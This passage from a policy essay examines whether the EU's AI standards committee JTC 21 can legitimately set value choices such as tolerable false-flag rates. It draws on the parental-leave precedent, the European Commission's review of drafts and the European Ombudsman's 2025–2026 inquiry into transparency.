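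That is a good argument for keeping companies involved. A provider of exam software knows why its system confuses a nervous student with a cheating one, and a committee without such people would write poor tests. But this expertise does not justify letting companies choose how many honest students the system may flag. The Commission could also ask members to disclose their interests without excluding those who have them.

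Participation by experts on rights has a similar limit. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has studied high-risk AI by interviewing providers, deployers and specialists in fields such as education, migration and social benefits. ETUC reported that the Agency presented the results with ANEC in February 2026. Such research can show drafters that a false accusation may harm someone more than a delayed payment. But the Agency's task is to advise, and its advice would not entitle a private committee to decide how many false accusations are acceptable.

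### When participation does confer authority

EU law allows organised interests to stand in for Parliament in one field. In 1995 European federations of employers and trade unions, including ETUC, agreed on minimum rules for parental leave. The Council made the agreement binding through a directive, without a vote in Parliament. An association of small businesses that had been excluded from the negotiations challenged the directive in court. In 1998 the EU's lower court held in case T-135/96 that, because Parliament had no vote, the people had to take part through organisations that were together sufficiently representative, and that the Commission and the Council had to check that they were. The court found that the signatories were sufficiently representative and dismissed the case.

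A defender of JTC 21 could argue from this ruling that if unions and employers can agree on parental leave for millions of workers, a broad committee could perhaps agree on a fair limit for recruitment tools. But such a committee would need the kind of legal backing that the parental leave agreement had. The treaties expressly provide for agreements between employers and unions, but not for value choices by standards bodies. The Council adopted the parental leave rules as its own law, whereas a cited standard remains a private text. The committee would also have to be representative, and nobody can currently check whether JTC 21 is, because the Commission has no official figures on whom its members represent.

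Some of the people at risk also have no organisation of their own to speak for them. Workers have unions, and ETUC's members can hold it to account. People whom a fraud detector wrongly flags have little in common beforehand. Charities may speak for them, often well, but these people did not choose the charities and cannot dismiss them.

More modestly, CEN and CENELEC point to the public enquiry, the formal vote and greater efforts to inform the public than is usual for other standards, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They do so in a statement annexed to the European Commission's reply. ETUC explains that anyone in a member country can comment during the enquiry without belonging to the national standards body. These channels let outsiders warn the committee about a mistake. The committee must deal with their comments but doesn't have to follow them, so the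 enquiry is more like a public consultation on a bill than a vote on it.

### The Commission's review

A public institution could supply the authority that the committee lacks by making the final decision itself. The European Commission says it has responsibilities before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials have registered as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the application of the AI Act. They explain the law and point out problems early, but have no vote.

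About a dozen Commission officials took part in the February 2025 review of the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fit together. The Commission will also rely on its own staff for the final assessments. It had previously used the consultancy EY to assess standards in other fields. Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that EY works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21, and the Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards.

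This is much more than a formality, and officials who attend meetings for years will understand a draft better than outsiders who see it at the end. But the problems listed from the February review all concern the quality of the texts. None concerns a draft that tolerated too much harm, perhaps because the drafts set no levels of tolerable harm.

The European Commission says it will assess whether a standard offers "a guaranteed level of protection" under the Act's requirements, but without interfering with the technical content. Officials can assess a test of whether software keeps its logs this way, but not a clause that allows an exam system to flag 2% of honest students. To judge whether that limit protects students enough, they need their own view of how many false accusations are acceptable.

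Publishing the reasons for each citation would show whether the officials had formed such a view and taken responsibility for the 2% limit. If their only reason was that the limit is measurable, the committee would still have made the choice.

### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was not ensuring an open, balanced and accountable process. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, so she has no power over CEN and CENELEC, which are private standards bodies. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the standards bodies would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about how much protection people should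 get.

She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She thought this hard to reconcile with rulings such as James Elliott. The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete and that it fully accepted its duty to monitor the process and assess the final drafts. It thus accepted responsibility more clearly in the inquiry than it had to the campaigners.

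Access to documents remained in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality. The Commission answered that it did not hold them. That is a full explanation for the affiliations, since the platform where the committee keeps its documents does not list them. It is less convincing for the minutes, because five officials from the responsible unit can open that platform.

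The Commission also argues on legal grounds that the 2024 ruling on free access does not cover drafts and minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. It adds that releasing these documents could harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho observed that the Court had taken no position on such documents.

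Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society participation. She found that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

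Anjinho's decision is good evidence against the claim that the Commission simply approves whatever industry writes. Her team inspected internal documents that the campaigners had never seen, and she had no evident reason to flatter the Commission. But her finding concerns how the Commission carries out its task, not whether legislators were entitled to leave the choices in her opening letter to private bodies and a reviewing institution. When she decided, the Commission had cited only EN 18286, which sets no level of accuracy, bias or risk. The review has not yet been tested on a clause that does set one, the kind that matters most to the argument against delegation.

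More openness could help the institutions that have a mandate, though it would not give JTC 21 one either. The European Parliament can formally object to a standard. If the minutes showed that the committee had considered a limit of 0.5% for falsely flagged exams and settled on 2% because providers found the lower figure too expensive, members of Parliament would know what to object to. If they had only the final text, they might take the 2% for an engineering result.
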